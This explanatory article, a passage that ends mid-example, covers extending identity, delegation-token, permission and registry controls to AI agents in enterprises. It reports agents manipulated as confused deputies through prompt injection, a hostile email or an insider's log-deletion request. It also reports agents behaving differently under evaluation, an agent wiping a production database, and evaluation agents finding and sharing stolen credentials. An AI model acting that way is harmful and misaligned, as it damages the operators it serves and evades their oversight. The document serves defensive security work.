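# Extending existing enterprise controls to AI agents: identity, permissions, change management, incident response and procurement

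## What do existing enterprise controls assume, and what does an AI agent change?

Enterprise controls are the rules, procedures and technical mechanisms an organisation uses to limit what people and programs can do with its money, data and systems. Even a company that has never bought an AI product has many of them. It gives each employee a login and revokes it when they leave, requires managers to approve large purchases, tests software before installing it, plans for website outages, and checks suppliers before signing contracts. Many organisations now give AI agents some of the work these controls cover, and their security, audit and purchasing staff have to work out how far the existing controls apply to agents.

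An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A tool is anything the model can operate through software, such as a search function, a mailbox or a payment system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government agencies wrote together, contrasts agents with generative AI, which produces text and images for a person to use. An agent acts on other systems itself. Its user may set a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, without specifying the steps. Some agents also create sub-agents to do parts of the job.

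A delegated action is one an agent takes with authority given to it by a person or an organisation. A payroll script also acts with its company's authority, but a programmer chose each of its steps and a colleague could read them beforehand. With an agent, the person or organisation delegating sets the goal and the permissions, and the model chooses the steps later. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) identifies the difficulty peculiar to agents as having to write a policy before anyone knows which actions it must cover. The operator, which runs the agent in its own systems, also shares responsibility with the vendor, which supplies it.

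Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives the example of a company's purchasing agent that searches approved suppliers' catalogues, looks up contract data, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. It can also write to suppliers and ask colleagues for approval. A person must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000, but orders below that sum can go out without human review. Koch chose the figure for illustration, and neither the international standards body ISO nor the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prescribes one.

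### What the disciplines do for employees and ordinary software

Identity and access management (IAM) is the discipline of identifying principals, verifying them and deciding what they may do. A principal is any person, program or agent that a system can grant rights to. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists role-based access control among the established methods. Under it, rights depend on a person's job, so a buyer can raise an order and an accountant can pay the invoice. Programs also have accounts, which organisations have often managed badly. ITSM.tools' *Why AI Agent Governance Belongs in ITSM*, by a marketing writer at the software vendor ManageEngine, describes program accounts from a decade ago whose permissions nobody had reviewed and whose owners nobody could name.

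Workflow controls fix the order in which work passes from one person to the next. An approval gate is a point where an action waits for a person's decision. Separation of duties means that no single principal can both start and approve a sensitive action, so the buyer who raises an order cannot also release it. Software can enforce the sequence, but it relies on the human approver's judgement, for example to notice that a supplier's bank details changed last week.

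Change management covers changes to systems in use. Someone assesses the risk of each change, someone approves it, and the team tests it, prepares a way to undo it, and records what changed and when. With ordinary software, the natural unit of change is the release, because the code that passed the tests stays the same until the next release.

Incident response starts when something has gone wrong, typically with an alert or an outage. Responders contain the damage, for instance by disabling an account or taking a machine off the network. They restore the service, then look for the cause by reading the logs and talking to the person who was using the system.

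Procurement controls what comes into the organisation. A buyer checks the supplier's finances and security, reads the product's documentation, negotiates terms on liability and support, and revisits these questions when the contract is up for renewal. Hiring is the rough equivalent for employees.

### The assumptions they share

AI agents make four assumptions behind existing enterprise controls less reliable. Few organisations wrote these assumptions down, because employees and ordinary programs mostly satisfied them. The controls assume that each account has one known actor behind it, that software behaves the same way between releases, that work proceeds at human speed, and that there is a person to question afterwards.

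An agent may work under the login of the employee who started it, share an account with other agents, or pass part of the job to a sub-agent, so that one name in a log stands for several actors. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity. The figure is second-hand and depends heavily on how respondents interpreted "clearly". Giving the agent its own account does not fully solve the problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that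 someone without those privileges manipulates into using them. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out each step.

The second assumption fails even when nobody touches the system. The same prompt can lead an agent to act differently on different days, because the model's output is partly random and its context and surroundings vary. Agents also change in ways that nobody treats as a release. ITSM.tools lists edited instructions, model updates, new data sources and permissions that expand unnoticed, and says most of these happen without review, testing or documentation. "Most" is an impression rather than a measurement, but any one of these changes can alter what an agent does. Testing beforehand also proves less than it does for conventional software, because a passed test covers only a sample of the agent's possible behaviour, and the six agencies warn that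 agents may behave differently under evaluation. Employees are inconsistent too, but organisations manage that through supervision, contracts and the employee's own interest in keeping the job, whereas an agent usually arrives as software and gets the checks designed for software.

An AI agent wiped the production database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. Neither a weekly log review nor an on-call engineer can respond that quickly. A faulty script could do the same damage just as fast, but someone could have read the script first, whereas an agent may choose the destructive command only seconds before running it. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports the government's statement that serious incidents with agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the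 emergencies existing response mechanisms are meant to handle.

Existing controls also assume there is a person to question. An investigator can ask an agent why it chose a supplier, but a language model can give a plausible answer whether or not it matches the real cause. When different agents handle planning, retrieval and execution, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners expect difficulty even in identifying which component made the error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approval authority, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. Security.NL's *Brits NCSC* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also holds people responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, for its access and safeguards, and for the consequences. Before an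 agent interacts with real systems, the NCSC wants an organisation to know who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it.

### Explicit and evidence-ready controls

While the four assumptions held, organisations could leave many details of their controls unwritten. A purchasing manual might require a manager's approval for larger orders, and staff would know roughly what "larger" meant and which manager to ask. With an agent, somebody has to spell this out. A control becomes explicit when someone rewrites such a judgement as a condition that a program can check, and evidence-ready when the check leaves a record that a third party can later use to confirm that it ran and see the result.

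*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating enterprise agents, finds that enterprises often have policies, but not always in a form that an AI system can execute. Authority must also be defined in a form the system can execute, including who the user is, what that user has delegated, what the agent itself may do and which actions it must escalate. User access and agent access are not interchangeable, so an employee may be authorised to sign for EUR 50,000 when her purchasing agent is not.

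Koch offers a template for the rewriting, a list of seven elements that every control should name:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

The template might look like this for the EUR 5,000 rule. The evidence items are Koch's, and the other entries are one plausible way to fill it in.

| Element | Meaning | In the EUR 5,000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | the acting principal | the purchasing agent, working for a named employee |
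| x | the class of action | placing a purchase order |
| r | the protected resource or outside effect | the company's money and its commitment to the supplier |
| φ | the condition | the order is worth more than EUR 5,000 |
| δ | the decision: allow, deny, escalate, only log, or rewrite | escalate to a human approver |
| ε | the evidence | approval token, requester's identity, time, entry in an unalterable log |
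| o | the accountable owner | the procurement department |

The rule as written allows two orders of EUR 3,000 to the same supplier on the same afternoon, although together they exceed the limit. A human buyer would know that splitting an order is cheating, but for the agent, someone has to add a limit on the total per supplier and decide how many days it covers. Koch makes the general point that each of an agent's steps can look harmless while the whole sequence is unacceptable.

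Not every judgement can be rewritten as an automatic check. Koch's criteria for an automatic check are that a program can observe the event before it happens, the rule is determinate, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would come too late. The approved-supplier list and the EUR 5,000 limit meet them. Koch's company also wants its ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and open to challenge, but no precise test exists for that, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. An automatic check for fairness might run without error but measure something else.

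A control can also be explicit without leaving the evidence an auditor needs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a very similar procurement agent that correctly stops for approval and records it, but doesn't link the record to the approver, the state of the order at that moment or anything that would let an auditor replay the step. If somebody disputes the purchase a year later, even if it was sound, the company can show that it was approved but not who approved it or what that person saw. Both papers reason from worked examples and did not run an agent, so they show what a complete control would contain but not how well one performs.

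### The position of the Five Eyes agencies

Governments favour extending existing controls to AI agents, with reservations. The main text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which appeared on 1 May 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) credits it to six agencies from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency of the United States; the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security; and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary, describes the text as the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents, with over 100 recommendations in 30 pages.

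These recommendations are non-binding advice for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies describe the material as general in nature and accept no liability for its use.

The agencies treat AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, because they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the usual threats. Organisations should therefore manage agents within their existing security frameworks, including identity and access management (IAM) and incident response, rather than build a separate discipline. For now, the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, expand their use in steps, and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process could be eliminated, which may be safer than automating it with an agent. Until standards and testing methods mature,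 operators should expect unexpected behaviour and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners caution that governance mechanisms "designed for human actors do not always translate effectively" to agents, but they do not specify in general which ones carry over. Opinions differ on this. ITSM.tools, a vendor of service-management software with a commercial interest in the answer, holds that extending existing controls requires nothing new, while others think agents need controls of their own. The agencies also do not put a figure on "low-risk". Each operator therefore has to decide whether the term covers a purchasing agent that can commit EUR 4,900 without human review, presumably taking into account how many such orders it could place in an hour.

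Agencies in the US, Canada and the UK have continued to work on the details. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a project in February 2026 to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. Canada issued its own web edition of the joint guidance in July and modified it in September, according to the page data of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). In the UK, the NCSC had followed the joint text with a short summary advising readers to start small and apply existing security practice and governance from the outset, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, the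 NCSC added interim advice on sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment), human oversight and tight access. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

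## How can an organisation tell which agent acted, and for whom?

Suppose a company's purchasing log shows that Ruth Doyle, a buyer, ordered office chairs for EUR 4,200. If the company's AI purchasing agent uses Doyle's password, she may have placed the order herself, or the agent may have placed it on her instructions or because of a sentence in a supplier's email. The log would show the same login in each case. Doyle can deny the order and nobody can prove her wrong, so the company has lost non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly disown an action. The security team also cannot cut off the agent's access without locking Doyle out.

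A shared service account, a login that belongs to a program, replaces Doyle's name in the log with an account name that is no more useful. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team on a tight deadline that connects a procurement agent through an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its delegated authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. If a nightly script used the same account, the account name would not show whether the agent or the script had acted.

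### Shared credentials, long-lived keys and local accounts

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, warns against several old bad practices that early users of agents have revived, including credential sharing. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and company logins. An agent may even ask for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent request more input from its user during a task. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user who wants the job finished may type in a password anyway.

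An API key does not prove who is using it. It is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access, and many keys work for months or years. Keys are quick to set up, but developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

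An agent that runs under a local user account doesn't need to be given a password. When a developer starts a coding agent on her laptop, it inherits her account's access, and her employer's systems record its commands as hers. It may act without her full understanding or consent. NIST expects local agents to remain in use because many developers prefer them, and recommends running them inside a sandbox or a hardened harness (the software around the model that controls what it can do). Either can limit the damage, but the logs still won't identify the agent unless it also has its own identity.

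### From registration to access token

An organisation can instead treat the agent as a separate principal and link it to the person it works for. This takes several steps, most of which use standards that predate AI agents.

Before the purchasing agent receives any credential, someone enters it in an agent registry, which lists the owner, purpose and rights of each of the organisation's agents. The owner might be the head of procurement, and the purpose might be to order from approved suppliers on behalf of the company's buyers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that systems refuse any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the registry. This check makes the registry a control as well as a document, because an agent that a department sets up without registering it gets no access. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the digital identity software vendor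 SpruceID, also proposes that the agent's identity data cover its hardware and software context and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person.

The running program then has to prove that it is the registered agent. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of specifications for giving identities to running programs (workloads). SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, has a component on each machine that examines the program asking for an identity. It can check, for example, which machine and container the program runs in and which system account started it. If these match what an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a signed document containing the agent's name, such as `spiffe://example.com/agent/purchasing`. The document expires after a short time, often within an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically while the program runs. This means no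 one has to keep a permanent secret, such as a password, in a configuration file where it could be stolen.

SPIFFE establishes which program is running, but the purchasing system must also check what Doyle has allowed the agent to do. OAuth 2.0, the standard many apps use to request access to a user's calendar, lets Doyle grant the agent limited rights without revealing her password. She signs in to an authorisation server, usually her company's login service, which issues an access token, a digital credential that a program presents to show which rights it has. A token normally has an expiry time and a scope, which is the set of operations and resources it covers.

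The last step combines the two identities. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, specified OAuth token exchange in 2020 in a document numbered RFC 8693. The agent sends the authorisation server a token that represents Doyle (the subject token) and one that represents itself (the actor token), and asks for a new token for the purchasing system. The server verifies both, checks whether its policy allows this agent to act for this user, and issues the new token. Decoded, it might look like this, with invented names and values:

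```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.example.com",
  "sub": "ruth.doyle",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/purchasing"
  },
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "iat": 1793628000,
  "exp": 1793628300,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hT9w...Q4c" }
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the subject, Doyle, and `act` identifies the actor, the purchasing agent. The issuer, `iss`, is the company's login service, and the audience, `aud`, is the only system that should accept the token. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they make the token valid for five minutes, from 14:00 to 14:05 UTC on 2 November 2026. The `cnf` field ties the token to a key that the agent holds. The server signs the whole token, so the purchasing system can detect any alteration. The limits of the `scope` field are a question of permissions.

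The audience field also guards against the agent skipping the exchange. The agent handles Doyle's own token during the exchange, so it could try to present that token directly to the purchasing system and pass for her. If the login service lists only the agent's application as the token's audience, the purchasing system will reject it, and the agent has to go through the exchange that adds its name.

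Sometimes an agent acts without a user. When the purchasing agent reorders printer paper overnight, no buyer has signed in, so the agent obtains a token with itself as the subject. The log then identifies only the agent, and the company has to look up the accountable owner in the registry. An agent may also act for several principals in one task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes. If the purchasing agent combines requests from three buyers into one order, a token that names only Doyle misattributes the other two buyers' requests. The company could require a separate order for each buyer, or attribute the combined order to the department and record the buyers separately.

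### Delegation and impersonation

RFC 8693 supports both delegation and impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts for Doyle, as in the token above. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that names only Doyle, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from her. Both tokens can have the same scope and expiry time. A company can therefore adopt token exchange, report that its agents use modern credentials, and still have logs that attribute the agents' actions to employees. Even with delegation, an application that records only the `sub` field leaves the agent's name out of its logs.

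Impersonation has legitimate uses, such as with an old application that accepts only a username, but official advice for agents points towards delegation. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST's later design tenets similarly call for each agent to be distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The person who launched an agent may be neither its registered owner nor the user it is serving, so a registry and a log may need to record the three separately.

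Even a perfect delegation token shows only whose authority the agent used, so it does not reveal a confused deputy. If an instruction hidden in a supplier's email leads the agent to order the chairs, the token still names Doyle. Booth and colleagues treat the origin of prompts and input data as a separate area of work in NIST's identity project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a related concern from Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, that an agent may show a valid login even though nobody has verified the user's specific intent.

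### Chains of agents

The purchasing agent might start a sub-agent to compare quotes, and the sub-agent might need supplier prices from the contract database. It exchanges the token it received for a new one, in which the server nests one actor inside another:

```json
"sub": "ruth.doyle",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/quotes/7f3a",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/purchasing"
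  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the quote-comparison agent, and the inner one identifies the purchasing agent that acted before it. Each further delegation adds a layer, with the earliest actor nested deepest, and an auditor can trace the chain back to Doyle.

Under RFC 8693, however, the database must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only. If the company wants to refuse any request that has passed through an agent that reads outside email, the contract database would violate the standard if it enforced that rule by searching the nested entries.

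The company can make such decisions at each exchange instead. When the purchasing agent hands work to the quotes agent, the authorisation server can identify both and either refuse the exchange or issue a token with a narrower scope. That scope sits at the top level of the token, where the database may act on it. This works only if somebody has written a rule for the handover. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to prohibit unapproved delegation that lacks explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains. An industry commentary, NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, likewise recommends an explicit policy for chained actions. It argues that OAuth's on-behalf-of patterns suit one actor working for another, but that accountability can fragment once agent A delegates to B and B calls C. Nested actors partly address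 this by preserving the history, but every server along the way has to write the entries and every log has to keep them.

Chains that cross company boundaries are harder. A commenter on NIST's post, from the security company Hushmesh, points out that an agent is only as trustworthy as the domain that creates and runs it, including its administrators and key management. A supplier that receives Doyle's token from another company has to trust that company's login service, and each further company in the chain adds another login service to trust. Hushmesh is right about this dependency, though it sells an alternative.

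A supplier may also need to know whether Doyle can commit her employer at all. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank of the infrastructure governments have for answering such questions. She rated it strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The means of confirming that a specific action is within the agent's authority remained "to be built". In her view, a record of delegated authority should name the principal, the grantor and the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, and whether the actor may delegate further. It should also show whether the authority is individual or joint, which matters where a company requires two signatures. The token above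 has no field for this.

### Proof of possession

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, like a cinema ticket. A thief who copies the purchasing agent's token from a log can place orders until it expires, and the purchasing system will attribute them to the agent and Doyle. A five-minute lifetime gives the thief less time, but a program can still place many orders before the token expires.

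Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a 2023 extension to OAuth, addresses this by tying the token to a key. The agent creates a public key and a matching private key, and keeps the private key secret. When it requests a token, the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token, which is the `jkt` value in the example. With each request to the purchasing system, the agent sends a short proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The purchasing system checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the token and that the proof matches the request. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce a new proof, because signing one requires the private key.

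NIST says DPoP can mitigate many token theft scenarios. However, an attacker who controls the agent's machine may still be able to use the private key, and one who manipulates the agent through prompt injection does not need to steal anything, because the agent itself will sign the proof for the harmful order. For calls between agents and from agents to services, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. This also ties access to a key, and has the same weakness if the agent itself misbehaves.

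### Joiners, movers and leavers

Organisations give employees accounts when they join, change their access rights when they move jobs, and remove their access when they leave. The personnel department usually triggers each step because it knows who has been hired, transferred or dismissed. Agents have no personnel department, so the registry has to trigger these steps instead. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which Booth and colleagues list among their candidate standards, can then carry the changes to other systems automatically. SCIM creates, updates and revokes identities but does not decide who should have one.

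The joiner step is hard to apply to sub-agents, because one that exists for four minutes to compare quotes will finish before an administrator could register it by hand. An organisation can instead register the type of sub-agent in advance, with its owner, its purpose and the parent agents that may start it, and let software issue an identity to each instance. In the chain above, `quotes` is the registered type and `7f3a` is the instance. The issuing system has to record which parent started which instance, and keep that record long after the instance has gone. Appendix A of the guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, so the leaver step for a sub-agent can be automatic.

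A longer-lived agent can become a mover without anyone noticing. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities evolve while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same, Biometric Update reports. The purchasing agent might gain a tool that reads the whole contract archive, yet keep the registry entry from when it could only search catalogues. The people an agent acts for also change jobs. If Doyle transfers to marketing, her right to buy office furniture should end, and the login service should then stop issuing tokens that let the agent buy it in her name.

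Departures are the most awkward case. When Doyle leaves the company, the personnel department reports it and the login service disables her account. The agent can't obtain new tokens in her name, and existing ones soon expire. But if Doyle was the agent's owner and not just a user, nobody is now responsible for it, and it can go on reordering printer paper under its own identity. An agent that borrowed her password would have stopped the day she left. Organisations that give agents their own identities therefore need to link the agent registry to personnel records, so that an owner's departure either transfers the agent to a named successor or suspends it.

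Organisations also retire agents when a project ends or a better product replaces them. Kantara's list of risks includes orphaned identities that remain after an agent is retired and dormant credentials that an attacker can exploit. Besides deleting the program, someone has to revoke its keys, remove it from other systems' permission lists and keep its registry entry, marked as retired, so that an investigator can still interpret earlier logs.

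All of this depends on an accurate registry, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend comparing it periodically with the agents actually running. Suppose the registry lists 40 agents, while cloud accounts, gateways and application logs show 46 active ones, of which 38 match an entry. The other eight active agents are unregistered, and each needs to be assigned an owner or shut down. Two registered agents show no activity, and their credentials are probably candidates for removal. A weekly snapshot would miss nearly all sub-agents, so the comparison for them has to use the record of identities issued during the week. Both methods may miss agents running under local user accounts, because they look like employees to other systems. Finding them requires an inventory of the software on people's machines.

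### When is it still the same agent?

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Respondents took different positions, though these may differ less in practice than they appear to.

A lasting identity lets an auditor look up what the purchasing agent did last year under a single name. A per-task identity makes attribution more precise and gives a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but a busy agent may go through thousands of identities a week, and the organisation needs a record linking them to interpret the agent's history. SpruceID recommends a persistent identity for accountability and short-lived permissions for each task or session. The purchasing agent's token already works roughly this way,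 since the SPIFFE name stays the same while the token lasts five minutes.

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, instead proposes a short-lived, unique identity bound to verifiable claims, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check the identity and its claims at every critical operation. If the purchasing agent switched to another model, the new signature would not match the old claim, so the agent could not keep the previous model's approval unnoticed.

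Verifying an agent's identity is harder when its model runs on a vendor's servers. The operator usually cannot inspect the model file and must rely on the version name the vendor supplies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask for attestation, a cryptographic proof that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code. But the code around a hosted model can stay the same while the model changes. An organisation can fingerprint the agent's written instructions, or system prompt, because they are only text, but the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves may change on every run. Treating each of those changes as a new agent would make identities too short-lived to be useful.

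No official rule settles when a changed agent counts as a new one. One workable approach is to keep the agent's name when its model or system prompt changes but give it a new version number, record that number in every log entry, and require fresh approval before the new version uses the old rights. An investigator could then separate what the purchasing agent did before a model update from what it did afterwards. A change of purpose would be a better reason for a new registration, since the original approval was based on the purpose.

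### NIST's project and the unfinished standards

NIST is working on these questions through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues took comments on their concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They limited the initial project to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation controls both the agent and the systems it reaches, and excluded agents from untrusted external sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in the conference abstract *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Biometric Update reports around 650 by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments.

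The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (US federal agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The NCCoE also decided to look at consumer uses, where a business has little control over the agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

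The foundations are mature, and the gaps are mostly in long delegation chains and in links between organisations. The descriptions of unfinished work below are based on NIST's August 2026 account, except for OAuth 2.1, whose draft status comes from the February concept paper.

| Specification | Use in attribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | gives a running program a verifiable name | available, with SPIRE as an implementation |
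| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | can name both the user and the acting agent | published in 2020 |
| DPoP | ties a token to the agent's key | published in 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | the version of OAuth that MCP follows | draft |
| WIMSE | extends workload identity across several systems | emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | lets a company's login service vouch for a user to another application | emerging |
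| Transaction Tokens | carry the context of a request along a chain and narrow its rights | in development |

NIST has moved faster on token protection. The August post cited a draft on token management, and on 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

People in the field disagree about how much of this work should be new. According to Biometric Update, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that the community is divided between evolutionary and revolutionary approaches to standards, and that the evolutionary camp is larger. Its size is weak evidence that its approach works, because the count covers only people who chose to write to NIST, many of them vendors. Before NIST's consultation, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper in October 2025. *Identity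 Management for Agentic AI* covers both the resources already available for securing today's agents and the questions that highly autonomous agents raise about delegated authority and access control at scale. Its lead editor, Tobin South, also worked on a 2025 proposal that builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect to make delegation to agents authenticated, authorised and auditable.

Organisations may also not have implemented everything that existing standards offer. In its reply to a separate NIST request on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the fine-grained results that people and agents expect from identity infrastructure and what organisations have implemented. Biometric Update reports that Kantara's working group set out to extend its existing catalogue of identity risks to agents but concluded that it needed a separate one. This gives some support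 to the case for new protocols, but a separate list of risks does not necessarily require them, and several of the entries, such as orphaned identities and dormant credentials, are familiar from ordinary accounts.

SpruceID argues that OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM do not fully handle delegation chains or permissions that pass between organisations, and that signed digital credentials of the kind it sells could handle both. To test this, it asked the NCCoE to build a demonstration comparing OAuth delegation with credential-based permissions on scalability, security and operating effort. The NCCoE intends to publish a practice guide with example implementations from its laboratory, but the abstract for Galluzzo's session on 10 November still described the demonstration project as planned.

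## What should an agent be allowed to do, and how is that enforced?

The purchasing agent's token has the scope `orders:create`. That scope covers Ruth Doyle's office chairs for EUR 4,200, but it would also cover a delivery van for EUR 42,000, because it limits only the kind of operation. If the agent bought the van, a good log would record that it acted on Doyle's behalf. To prevent the purchase, the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do and enforce that decision where the agent cannot alter it.

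### Least privilege for an unpredictable task

The traditional rule is least privilege, which gives a principal only the rights its task needs, and only while it needs them. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, partly because a program with fewer rights does less damage when it goes wrong. The rule is tedious but not difficult to apply to a payroll script, because a programmer can read the code, list the database tables it uses and grant access to only those.

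An agent's required actions might not be fully predictable at deployment, which makes it hard to grant only the permissions it needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege in that case, but their concept paper leaves the question open. In practice, organisations often grant too much. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. NIST warns that moving to modern authorisation protocols can leave the same broad, role-based rights in place.

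The alternative is to start the agent with too few permissions. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a system that refuses every action nobody has defined and records the attempt. Suppose the purchasing agent notices a duplicate order and tries to cancel it, but the company has no rule about cancellations. The system refuses, and an administrator sees the new entry and decides whether to allow cancellations and within what limits. The record has one row per type of action, so an agent that keeps retrying a refused action doesn't flood the table. Each row contains the names of the action's parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet judged which values are sensitive.

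Over time, the list of permitted actions should come to resemble the agent's real work. The paper comes from Aurite AI, which built the system, and reports private pilots without measurements, so it doesn't show how long this takes or how much work stalls in the meantime. An administrator who gets thirty such entries a day may start allowing them without much thought.

### The confused deputy

Even an agent with carefully chosen rights can use them on behalf of the wrong person. Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988 for an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user told the compiler to save debugging output to the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the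 compiler's rights instead of the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a modern equivalent. A company's patching agent installs security updates and has broad write access to the file systems of company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing what may have been the company's best record of an intrusion. The request contains no hidden text or technical trick, and clearing old logs is routine maintenance, so a filter for suspicious prompts could easily let it through.

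The company could start by restricting the agent's rights. If the agent could write only to the folders that hold installed software, the deletion would fail. But patches may change files in many parts of a machine, so a list of the necessary folders could be almost as broad as the original access. It would be safer to give the agent one operation, such as asking an installer to apply an update signed by the software's maker, and no general right to write files. The agencies also recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

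These restrictions limit what the insider can do through the agent, but he can still misuse it. For example, he could have it install a genuine patch during the working day and restart every computer in the building. To prevent that, the system has to check whether the person making the request is allowed to order patches. The insider is not, so his request would be refused. An administrator who may both install patches and delete logs would pass that check. The company would then also need to limit what the agent can do on each task, so that a job to install patches never includes deleting logs.

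### The overlap of three sets of rights

These checks combine into one rule:

E = U ∩ A ∩ G

An agent may take an action only if three sets all contain it: the actions the user may take (U), the agent's ceiling, which is the most the agent may do for any user (A), and the grant for the current task (G). The overlap of these sets is the agent's effective permission (E).

Suppose Doyle asks the purchasing agent to buy office chairs from either Brightwell or Castle. The suppliers and limits below are invented.

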